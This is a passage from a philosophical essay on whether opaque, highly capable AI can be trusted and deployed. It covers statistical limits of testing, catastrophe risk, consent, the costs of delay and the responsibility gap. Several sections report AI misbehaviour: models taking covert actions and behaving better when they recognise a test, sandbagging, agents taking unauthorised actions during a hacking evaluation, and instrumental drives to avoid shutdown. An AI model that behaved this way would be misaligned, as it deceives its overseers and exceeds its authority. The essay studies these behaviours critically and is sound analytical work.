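*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Durán and Jongsma, points out that they deny that trust requires transparency in one passage and call transparency necessary in another. Its more important objection is that a system's record can go out of date, whereas aspirin works the same way every year. Suppose a system learns, correctly, that doubtful scans from one postcode often mean serious cancer, because a factory there is poisoning people. If the factory closes, the system may go on diagnosing serious cancer too often. Surgeons would then remove tumours that would never have harmed anyone, and the mistake would be hard to spot because the patients would appear to have been cured.

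### The opacity of human minds

People also trust one another's decisions without observing the mental processes behind them. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes a psychology experiment that supports this point. Participants looked at two faces and chose the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

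Researchers discussed in The Psychologist argue that demanding more transparency from an accurate algorithm than from a less accurate person may harm society. The magazine cautions that there must first be clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate.

Peters accepts the experiments but thinks they miss how giving a reason can shape a person's later decisions. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience has, in effect, committed herself to that standard. She will tend to apply it to the next applicant, and her colleagues can complain if she doesn't. Her explanation may have been a poor account of the first decision, but it makes her later ones easier to predict. The AI explanation programs that Peters discusses have no such effect on the systems they describe. The contrast is less sharp for current language models, because a reason that a model writes can influence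 the rest of its answer, though it doesn't commit the model to the same standard in conversations with other people.

Hill gives a different reply in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. He grants that people and AI systems may be equally opaque but argues that human opacity is less dangerous. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so their hidden workings are fairly stable and much the same from person to person. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. Hill would not trust people either if new kinds of people kept appearing, with hidden motives that might include no concern for anyone else.

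Hill also calls the hidden workings of human minds safe, which is too generous given how many wars people have started. Even a tyrant has ordinary human abilities and needs thousands of people to carry out his orders, which partly protects everyone else. That protection would be weaker against a system far more capable than people, particularly one that could copy itself.

### Why those cases were safe

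Doctors could rely on aspirin because many people had taken the same substance, its harms were limited and usually visible, and the drug couldn't react to being studied. Very capable AI only partly meets these conditions.

Developers can easily run repeated trials, putting more questions to a model in a day than a drug trial has patients. But companies replace their best models every few months, and each new model may behave differently, so some of the evidence about the old one no longer applies. Testers also can't repeat some situations at all. If they want to know what a model would do with a real chance to escape human control, they can only simulate that chance.

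The harms of a drug trial fall mostly on its participants, and doctors watch them closely. Researchers could stop the lung cancer trial early because they were counting the cases. Harm from AI can also be limited and visible, as when a chatbot gives a wrong date, and companies learn from millions of such errors. But a model that could break into computer systems or help someone make a weapon might harm people far outside the test, perhaps before anyone noticed, and a catastrophe might leave nobody able to learn from it.

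Aspirin also works the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. This is the condition that very capable models are most likely to fail to meet, because a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only during tests.

### What a clean record proves

Even under ideal conditions, a record without failures is limited in what it can prove. Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of failing on every use, and one use doesn't affect another.

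1. The chance that it gets through one trial without failing is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it gets through *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*.
2. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run of *n* trials would happen only 5% of the time: (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
4. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. Therefore *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

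| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

After 10,000 clean trials, the evidence is still compatible with anywhere from zero to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Whether that many failures would matter depends on what they are. A company can apologise for 300,000 bad recipes and carry on, but 10,000 clean trials are nowhere near enough if even one failure would help somebody start an epidemic.

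The calculation also flatters real tests, because it rests on assumptions that often fail:

- **The trials are independent.** If 10,000 questions are really 100 situations with 100 wordings each, and the model reacts the same way to every wording, the testers have in effect run 100 trials. The bound is then 3%.
- **The tests resemble real use.** Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that no finite set of tests can cover all the situations a released model will meet. He notes that people kept discovering new abilities in leading models for months after release. Some users also search deliberately for whatever the testers missed.
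- **The model stays the same.** An update, a new tool or a longer memory can change its behaviour.
- **Testers notice every failure.** If they miss half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

People who trust testing rightly point out that skilled testers look for the situations most likely to cause trouble, much as an engineer loads a beam far beyond its normal weight. A thousand clean results on very hard tests may therefore be worth more than a million on easy ones, but it is hard to know how much more. The engineer knows that a heavier load strains a beam in the same way as a lighter one, only more. Nobody has a comparable theory of which questions are most likely to make a neural network fail, so testers rely on experience and ingenuity.

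### Lessons from safety-critical software

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. Suppose a flight-control program may fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need more than three centuries, and engineers would have to start again if they changed the program.

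In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend, because that would take an infeasible amount of testing. They also found that models predicting how reliability grows as programmers find and fix faults don't remove the need for this testing.

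Another idea was to have separate teams write the same program, so that the other versions could outvote a faulty one. If two versions failed independently, each once in 10,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But separate teams may make the same mistakes, and Butler and Finelli questioned the assumption that the versions fail independently. AI companies make a similar assumption when they use one model to monitor another. The assumption is particularly doubtful when both models learned from much the same data.

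Other specialists reached similar conclusions. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also recognises that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

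Aircraft fly with such software anyway, but their makers add a second kind of evidence by controlling how engineers write the code and checking it against a detailed specification. This gives them a partial understanding of the software, which has no real equivalent for a network whose parameters nobody wrote. The software engineers' experience therefore supports premise 2 only where failures must be extremely rare, because testing can measure everyday failures well.

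### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as outside it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined this assumption in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They measured "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then trained OpenAI's models to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting, and tested them in more than 180 simulated environments that differed from those used in training.

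The model o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found that this awareness affected behaviour, and that models took fewer covert actions when they treated a situation as a test than when they didn't. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising tests.

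Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Only one trial in ten then provides evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so the bound in the earlier calculation rises from 3/*n* to 30/*n*. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the model could still fail 3 million times in a billion uses. If it recognised every test, the trials would put no limit on how often it could misbehave outside them.

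Häggström considers this way of testing circular. Testers can trust the results only if the model isn't both able and inclined to deceive them, which is one of the things they are testing for. He notes that when OpenAI updated its safety rules in 2025, it listed sandbagging (a model pretending to be less capable than it is) as something it still hoped to develop tests for. He concludes that such testing is, strictly speaking, useless.

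Testing can still catch misbehaviour, as it did with o3, because a model that deceives testers only some of the time will sometimes give itself away. Researchers can also make tests more realistic, or look for signs of test awareness in a model's reasoning and internal activity, as Anthropic did with its Jacobian lens. But the second approach is interpretability research. If testers need it to judge whether their results are meaningful, testing depends on some understanding and cannot fully replace it.

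### Two episodes from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) took unauthorised actions that their developer, OpenAI, had not foreseen. METR investigated and reported that this happened during an evaluation of the agents' hacking abilities. Häggström had warned of this kind of risk in 2025, arguing that testing a model before deployment requires running it, which is already a limited form of deployment. He worried mainly about a model that could manipulate its testers. The July incident exposed the simpler problem that a test can harm people outside the laboratory if its barriers fail.

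Two months later, testing worked as its defenders say it should. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI could reach that decision by observing what the model did, without having to explain its parameters.

These episodes conflict less than they seem to. One clear example of dangerous behaviour proves that the behaviour is possible, while a test that finds none is much weaker evidence of safety, for the reasons behind the 3/*n* rule. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra therefore supports the claim that testing can stop a bad release, but not that a model which passes is safe. People outside the company also can't count the dangerous tendencies that its tests missed.

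If a later model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, passes tests that an earlier one failed, its developer may have removed the fault, or training may have taught the model to avoid it only in situations like those in the tests. Test scores alone may not show which happened. New tests that the developer did not use during training would help, at least until the model learned to recognise them too.

### Castle Bravo

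Better understanding has limits too. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, and it produced 15. Nielsen (2026) explains in *Which Future?* that the bomb contained two forms of lithium, and the designers believed that only lithium-6 would add to the explosion. But the other form, lithium-7, turned into tritium, which fuels fusion, far faster than they had expected. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and caused a disputed number of deaths.

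The designers knew far more about nuclear reactions than anyone knows about how a large language model works, and they still missed something decisive. Their mistake is evidence against the view that understanding would make very capable AI safe. Even with a good theory of their models, developers could be wrong about the one component that mattered, so they would still need tests and a wide margin for error.

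Premise 2, though, claims only that developers need understanding, not that understanding is enough, and Castle Bravo gives that claim some support. If experts with a detailed theory can be wrong by a factor of two and a half, developers without one should be less confident in their forecasts. The physicists' theory was also useful after it failed, because they could trace the mistake to a specific belief about lithium-7 and correct it. A developer whose model behaves unexpectedly may have no such belief to correct.

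Castle Bravo was itself a test, and it revealed the mistake only by harming people who had no part in it. For dangers of that size, testing would be a poor substitute for even incomplete knowledge beforehand. But people remember this test because it went wrong, and one famous failure can't show how often well-understood technologies surprise their designers.

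## Exposing people to a risk nobody can measure

The people under the Castle Bravo fallout had no say in the risk that the bomb's designers took with their lives. The rest of the objection depends on whether very capable AI could do such grave harm (premise 3) and whether it is wrong to expose people to that risk without their agreement or a sufficient justification (premise 4).

### Why very capable AI might be catastrophic

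Häggström, a mathematician, gives a short case for premise 3 in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the 2025 paper in which he also criticises safety testing:

1. It is possible to build a machine that far surpasses people at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world.
2. Developers could do this in the not-too-distant future.
3. Unless they make sure that the machine's goals match the ones they intend, it may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

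He thinks such a machine is possible because evolution is unlikely to have brought human intelligence anywhere near the limit, and because he sees thinking as information processing, which chips could do as well as brains. He accepts that people can reasonably disagree about when one might be built.

His case for the claim about goals is partly theoretical. The orthogonality thesis is that a system with any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a capable system will probably adopt certain intermediate goals whatever its final goal is. A system whose goal is to prove a theorem, for instance, has a reason to acquire more computers and to avoid being switched off before it finishes. He also cites laboratory studies in which current models misbehaved even though their developers had tried to train the misbehaviour out.

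Häggström rejects the reply that a program which only writes text can't hurt anyone. He says companies are giving models access to the internet, and a persuasive system could get people to act for it. The unauthorised actions of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 support at least his point about access.

The word "may" is the weak spot in this case, because the two theses allow for a system with harmful goals but don't show how likely training is to produce one. Amodei similarly complains that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about those systems turn out to be wrong. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, replies that if Amodei has learned something in the laboratory that makes the danger less likely, he owes everyone the details. Amodei's remark is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, including reassuring ones. But Premise 3 is only that the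 harm could happen, and nothing Amodei says rules that out.

### Reasons to think the risk is small

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023) why he was less worried than many of his friends. He accepts that a superintelligence could care about nothing except making paperclips, but he doubts that developers would build one like that without a good deal of effort, because he thinks learning usually improves people's goals as well as their abilities. His main evidence is that most of the best scientists and philosophers opposed the Nazis in the Second World War. He also finds it plausible that AI will remain a set of tools, no more able to plot against people than a search engine.

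In a comment below the post, another computer scientist, Boaz Barak, doubted the scenario in which an AI system behaves perfectly until it can seize control. He pointed out that modern AI systems do nothing perfectly, so they would probably not deceive people perfectly either.

The wartime evidence is weak. Aaronson lists exceptions such as Werner Heisenberg, and everyone in his sample had a human brain and upbringing. A network trained on human writing might pick up human concerns too, but someone would have to check. The idea that AI will remain a tool has also become harder to defend since 2023, because companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Barak's point that developers have a chance to catch a clumsy deceiver has held up better, though that chance shrinks as models become more reliable.

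Another reason for a low estimate of extinction risk in particular is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would not necessarily kill everyone, as the philosopher Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. This is only mildly comforting, since survivors who lost control of their future would still have suffered a grave harm.

### What the probabilities mean

Estimates of the risk differ widely. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman reckons that engineers who build the leading systems usually put the chance of AGI killing everyone at 1% to 20%, while Yampolskiy puts it above 99.99%. Häggström, whose own estimate is in double digits, reports that Amodei gave a range of 10% to 25% in 2023. Aaronson put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. He thought the race was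 at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

These are individuals' opinions, and they don't all answer the same question. For example, Fridman asked Yampolskiy about the next hundred years, while Aaronson's 2% excludes catastrophes in which AI is only one of several causes.

Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, later joked about the "rigorous Bayesian methodology" behind his figure. He had taken the geometric mean of about 50%, which his most worried friends might consider sane, and about 0.1%, which his other friends might:

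√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022, or about 2%

Any probability given for human extinction from general intelligence is a degree of belief, like the odds at which a person would bet. There are no past cases to count, as there are with airline crashes, and nobody has a theory from which to calculate the risk.

Degrees of belief are still useful. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% should support stronger precautions than someone who thinks it is 0.1%, and both can check whether their estimate fits their other beliefs. But a degree of belief does not bound the risk, because another well-informed person need not accept it.

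Pessimists can't measure the risk either. Yampolskiy reasons that developers would have to keep a superintelligence free of fatal errors for a century or more, and small yearly risks do add up. A constant risk of 9% a year would mean a 99.99% chance of a fatal error within a hundred years. But nobody has measured the yearly risk, and Yampolskiy himself argues that people cannot predict what a more intelligent system will do. If he is right, they can't be nearly certain that it will kill them.

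### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström begins his argument for restraint by imagining a person in a taxi with their two closest relatives. As the taxi approaches a canal, the bridge starts to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

Almost anyone would refuse. A passenger with 40 years left to live would be giving up, on average, about 146 days of life to gain five minutes. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. He points out three differences:

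- The taxi passengers know the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model.
- The stakes are far larger with AI. The benefits are worth much more than five minutes, but the possible loss is eight billion lives.
- The driver asks his passengers for permission, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the people he might be endangering.

Häggström thinks all of these make Altman's duty of restraint even stronger than the driver's. The lack of permission clearly does. The unknown probability is less straightforward, because the true figure might be one in a billion, which would make the release much safer than the jump. It counts against Altman only if people who gamble with other people's lives ought to know roughly what the odds are. It is reasonable to expect this of a taxi driver, and it is close to the requirement for developers in premise 4.

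The comparison of stakes is the weakest part of the argument. The jump is a bad bet because the gain is trivial compared with the loss. But if AI could cure most diseases, it would save lives, and the passengers would have to weigh those lives against the ones at risk.

OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month, and no catastrophe followed. That is only weak evidence that the decision was a good one, because a driver who jumps the bridge also lands safely 99 times out of 100.

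### Expected deaths

Some risks are too small to worry about. Häggström would not object to a manoeuvre with a one-in-10³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, because he runs greater risks whenever he crosses a street. He would shrug off the same chance of GPT-5 ending civilisation. At one in a million the question becomes harder:

8,000,000,000 people × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

This number is an average. There is a one-in-a-million chance that everybody dies, and otherwise nobody does. Häggström still calls the number "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

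Häggström does not rest his case on this calculation, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd results. The best-known example is Pascal's wager, in which even a slight chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. Counting future generations creates similar problems for AI risk. If 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, a conservative figure that Häggström takes from Bostrom's earlier work, a one-in-a-million risk amounts to 10 billion expected deaths. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which include people living in other galaxies, turn even a one-in-10³⁰ risk into trillions of expected deaths. Taken literally, this reasoning would rule out everyday actions such as crossing a street. Häggström therefore gives expected deaths serious weight but doesn't treat them as decisive. He also thinks the argument doesn't need future generations,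 since everyone alive now is in danger.

An expected-value calculation also includes the benefits, which is another drawback for an objector. About 170,000 people die every day, more than 20 times the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk. If a model with that risk brought forward the end of disease and ageing by a single day, the same arithmetic would favour releasing it.

### The Faust parameter and accumulated risk

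In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest probability of extinction at which a person would still let AI development continue, given all its benefits, including protection from other dangers such as nuclear war. Häggström doesn't state his own figure but says it is far below what he judges the current risk to be.

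With eight billion people, 2% is 160 million expected deaths. Häggström adds that it would be a mistake to apply the limit to each new model separately. If Altman may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, he may presumably take it again with GPT-6, and his competitors may take it with their own models. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the total after 35 releases is

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 1 − 0.49 = 0.51

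Humanity would then be slightly more likely to be extinct than alive. For the total risk to stay at 2%, each of the 35 releases could carry only about a 0.06% risk, or one in 1,700.

The total risk from many releases depends on whether their risks are independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that today's training methods always produce a deadly system, and otherwise no danger. The first release would show which is true, and the total risk would stay at 2% no matter how many releases followed. The total could also be higher than a calculation that assumes independence would give, because later models are more capable and surviving the early ones is little evidence that later ones are safe. In either case, a limit on risk has to cover all of development and every company. No company can keep to such a limit alone, since it doesn't control how much risk its rivals take.

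A Faust parameter is also a personal matter. A climber who accepts a 2% chance of death usually risks only her own life, but a developer who accepts the same chance in building general intelligence would impose it on eight billion people.

### Consent

In medicine, a doctor must explain a treatment, and the patient decides whether to accept its risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes this as giving a single non-expert a veto, even against the will of many experts. The system works because the main risk falls on the patient and her refusal leaves everyone else free to choose differently.

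Neither is true of a technology that affects everybody. Häggström draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who sees a dilemma. If every affected person has a veto, almost no large project can go ahead, because someone will always object to a new railway or power station. If people don't have a veto, they can't opt out, and Hansson thinks it is misleading to call this informed consent. He adds that consent comes too late, because people can accept or reject a finished plan but have no part in working out the alternatives.

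Häggström concludes that the medical model doesn't fit but that developers still need some collective, democratic form of consent. He has in mind elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He found no such elections in 2025, and he cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries would like to slow AI development. In his later reply to Bostrom, he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

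Aaronson thinks this demand would also have ruled out the printing press, electricity and the car. He points out that they caused enormous upheavals too, and that nobody gave their inventors the right to release them on the world. This is a good reply to anyone who wants a vote on every disruptive technology, but it is weaker against Häggström, because a printing press could not have killed everyone, and societies that disliked its effects could pass laws about them afterwards.

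The democratic proposal also has problems. If 60% of the world voted in favour, 3.2 billion people would face the risk against their will. A national election is easier to organise, but American voters can't agree to a risk on behalf of Kenyans. Still, a public decision would make somebody answerable to the people in danger, unlike a decision by a company's board.

A stronger objection is that people can't consent to a risk that nobody can describe. Informed consent requires knowing what might happen and how likely it is. If developers don't understand their systems well enough to know this, they can't tell the public, and even a unanimous vote to proceed would not be informed consent.

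In that form the objection is too strong. The first people to take a new drug also agree to effects that nobody can fully describe, and their consent can be valid if the researchers are honest about what they don't know. But a drug trial puts only a few people at risk, and they can drop out. People who regretted agreeing to a superintelligence might have no way to withdraw. Voters could still meaningfully approve a procedure, because they can understand one even if nobody understands the model. For example, a rule could set what evidence developers must produce before each further step and who has the power to stop them.

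### The deaths that delay would cause

Premise 4 also allows an exception for a sufficient justification, and the most serious candidate is that people will also die if development is delayed. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (Yampolskiy and Hunt, 2023) compares developing superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with a live round in almost every chamber. Bostrom rejects the comparison because someone who declines to play roulette is safe. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient immediately, but the patient will die of the disease without it.

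His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that with superintelligence they would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%.

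These limits seem absurdly high, partly because the choice is between now and never. The more realistic question is how much safety a year's delay has to buy. A rough break-even takes three steps:

1. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay costs 60 million lives.
2. Extinction would kill 8 billion people. If the delay lowers the probability of extinction by *d*, it saves *d* × 8 billion lives on average.
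3. The two are equal when *d* = 60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points.

Counting only people alive now, a year of work would therefore justify the delay if it cut the risk from 10% to 9%, but not if it cut it only to 9.5%. If the risk were already below 0.75%, no year-long delay could be justified on this basis.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions:

| Assumption | Reduction in risk needed per year of delay |
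|---|---|
| AI prevents every death | 0.75 points |
| AI prevents half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| AI prevents every death, but a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone | 0.6 points |
| AI prevents every death, and 10¹⁶ future people count equally | 0.0000006 points |

The 20% risk lowers the threshold because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the launch anyway. Even if the cures took ten years to arrive after the launch, a year's delay would still postpone them by a year. But if superintelligence couldn't stop people from ageing, most of the harm from waiting would disappear.

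Counting future people makes by far the largest difference. Extinction would prevent their lives and a short delay would not, so if they count, even a minute reduction in risk is worth a year's wait. Bostrom considers only people alive now, although in 2003 he showed that very long delays could be best if people who might live later are counted. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* had already observed that concern for existing people favours speed, according to *Superintelligence 27*, notes from a reading group on the book, so this is less of a change of mind than it appears.

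### How long to wait

Bostrom also derives the delay that maximises the life expectancy of people alive now. If *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m₀* the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m₁* the rate afterwards, the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

or no delay at all if this comes out negative. He sets *m₀* at 1/40 and *m₁* at 1/1,400. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year (*r* ≈ 0.105), the formula gives about eight months.

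The model sets *m₀* so that 2.5% of people die each year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years if everyone faces the same constant risk. But most people alive today are not yet old, and only about 0.75% of the population dies each year, so the model makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be. With 0.75% in the formula, the best delay rises from eight months to about eleven years. That is too long, since people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged, but it shows how much the recommendation depends on assuming the same constant risk for everyone.

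Other refinements move the best launch date earlier or later. People who care less about the distant future, or who value their first extra century more than their tenth, should want a later launch. People who are old, ill or poor should want an earlier one, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom finds that long delays make sense mainly when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. A long delay is unnecessary if safety improves quickly, and achieves little if safety hardly improves.

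He also expects a year's delay to improve safety more at some stages than at others. Once researchers have a system with general intelligence, they can study it directly and use it to help them. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He concedes that understanding can be worth waiting for, but he places the wait after the most dangerous system exists. Someone who thinks that training such a system is itself dangerous would want the wait to come earlier.

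A badly planned pause could also increase the danger. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen, without giving probabilities. For example, a pause could drive the work into military programmes or to less careful countries, or let computer hardware improve so much that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully, and would justify continuing development only if no workable design existed.

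Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out what people want. He believes most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a life of a thousand years. This is a guess, but Bostrom offers no evidence that they would accept. Many people also care about their descendants and humanity's survival, which a calculation of their own remaining years leaves out. Häggström is most troubled that Bostrom never mentions consent. The surgery comparison makes this omission easy to criticize, since surgeons ask for their patients' consent before operating.

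A defender of rapid development could answer that nobody has asked the dying whether they agree to a delay. But building a dangerous system exposes people to a new threat, whereas waiting leaves an existing one in place. Most people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, though not infinitely worse. Since 60 million people die each year, an objector can't rely on this distinction alone and needs some reason to think the delay would make AI safer.

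Bostrom says his results do not imply any particular policy. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum, he added that the best date overall would depend on other important factors he had not covered. His argument establishes that a halt has victims, but not that developers are entitled to choose between those victims and everybody else.

A separate argument for speed takes future generations into account. Humanity already runs some risk of destroying itself by other means, and a well-designed superintelligence might reduce it. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs this background risk against the danger of deploying AGI, and he was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish developers who value their own survival would accept a larger risk than that. The people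 best placed to deploy AGI therefore have reason to do so too soon, even if some risk is justified.

### The Trinity test

Physicists once faced a similar decision with better tools. Before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, members of the Manhattan Project wondered whether a bomb might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it would not, but Häggström recounts that because so much was at stake, three of them, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, looked into the question more closely. They found ignition very unlikely, but they ended their report, dated 1946, the year after the test, by still calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

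The atmosphere did not ignite, and scientists now know that it could not have. Häggström argues that the people in charge did not know this when they went ahead. He sees the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The company concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources, called for further research on such risks, and released the model.

The physicists had a specific disaster in mind and could use known physics to calculate whether the reaction would sustain itself, and another physicist could check their work. AI developers are worse placed in this respect because they have no comparable calculation for a more capable model. Trinity was also a single event, and later bomb-makers could learn something about the next explosion from its outcome, while AI developers face the question again with each new generation of systems.

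But Trinity is a poor model of how to decide. A small group acted in secret during a war, without asking the people whose lives they might have ended. Their calculation gave them a reason to think the test was safe, but it was no substitute for those people's consent. Even a good calculation can be wrong. Nine years later, the Castle Bravo explosion was much larger than other American bomb designers had predicted.

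### Who should have to prove what

The burden of proof matters a great deal when the evidence is this poor. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. Yampolskiy and Hunt likewise appeal to the precautionary principle, which requires those who introduce a technology to prove first that it is safe. They go further and say that merely probabilistic confidence in controlling superintelligence is not acceptable. No engineer could meet that standard for any technology, so in practice it amounts to a permanent ban.

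Aaronson warns that precaution can do great harm while its supporters feel sure they are saving the world. In his example, campaigners in the 1970s and 1980s made nuclear power so slow and expensive to build that countries burned more fossil fuel instead, which worsened climate change. The example shows that rejecting a technology can be dangerous, but it applies less well to AI, because the worst reactor accident would not have killed everyone, and engineers understood reactors well enough to estimate what an accident might do.

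There are still good reasons to put the main burden on developers. They know more about their systems than anyone else, they profit if things go well, and most of the people who would die if things went badly have no say in the decision. A mistaken delay also leads to deaths, but it leaves survivors who can end it, while a mistaken launch might leave nobody to correct the mistake.

This burden is fair only if it is possible to meet. A government could publicly set a maximum risk for the whole course of development, not just for each model, and require a developer to show outside experts that its next training run would stay within that limit. If premise 2 is right, no developer can yet do this for a very capable system, and the rule would stop such training until someone could. Supporters of the rule would then also have to show that the halt would happen and that researchers would use the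 time to reduce the danger enough to outweigh the harm of waiting.

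## Objections that hold even if nothing goes badly wrong

Even if a developer met that burden of proof and convinced everyone that its next model would not cause a catastrophe, some critics would still object to a system that nobody understands. They argue that nobody may be fairly answerable for what it does, that people can't find out why it decided against them, and that the system might be able to suffer. These objections do not depend on premise 3, but they may rule out less than the objection from risk does.

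### The responsibility gap

If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, uses this example to show how people normally divide responsibility for a machine. He then argues that the division fails for machines that learn:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
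2. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies what it will do. An operator who uses it on those terms takes over control, and the responsibility with it.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules through experience, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does in that case.
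5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

It follows that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm these machines do, and this will happen more often as their use spreads.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall in the long run, but not that nobody will ever wait half an hour, because the system learns by trial and error and has to make some errors to learn.

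Unlike this elevator, most chatbots have parameters that stay fixed between updates. This difference doesn't undermine step 3, because Matthias also relies on opacity, which remains after training ends.

Step 4 is harder to defend. A woman who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but she knows it may bite somebody. Someone who puts an unpredictable system to work likewise chooses to take a foreseeable risk. Matthias partly concedes this in his notes, where he says the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He calls that a different point and adds that there might have been no safer system to sell. But this point matters most to critics of AI companies, because they object to the decision to build and sell the system rather than to any particular output.

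Another of Matthias's examples shows how much people still decide. Researchers designed a program to diagnose lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, and set it up to rarely miss a cancer, even though this meant more false alarms. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for those false alarms, because the programmer did the best he could. Yet the programmer chose which kind of mistake the machine would make more often, and a healthy patient who spent a month expecting to die could reasonably ask him to defend that choice. He may have an excellent defence, in which case he deserves no blame, but he would still have answered for what he did.

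The same reasoning applies to the July 2026 incident, because OpenAI chose to test its agents' hacking abilities and chose the barriers around the test.

### Too many people to answer

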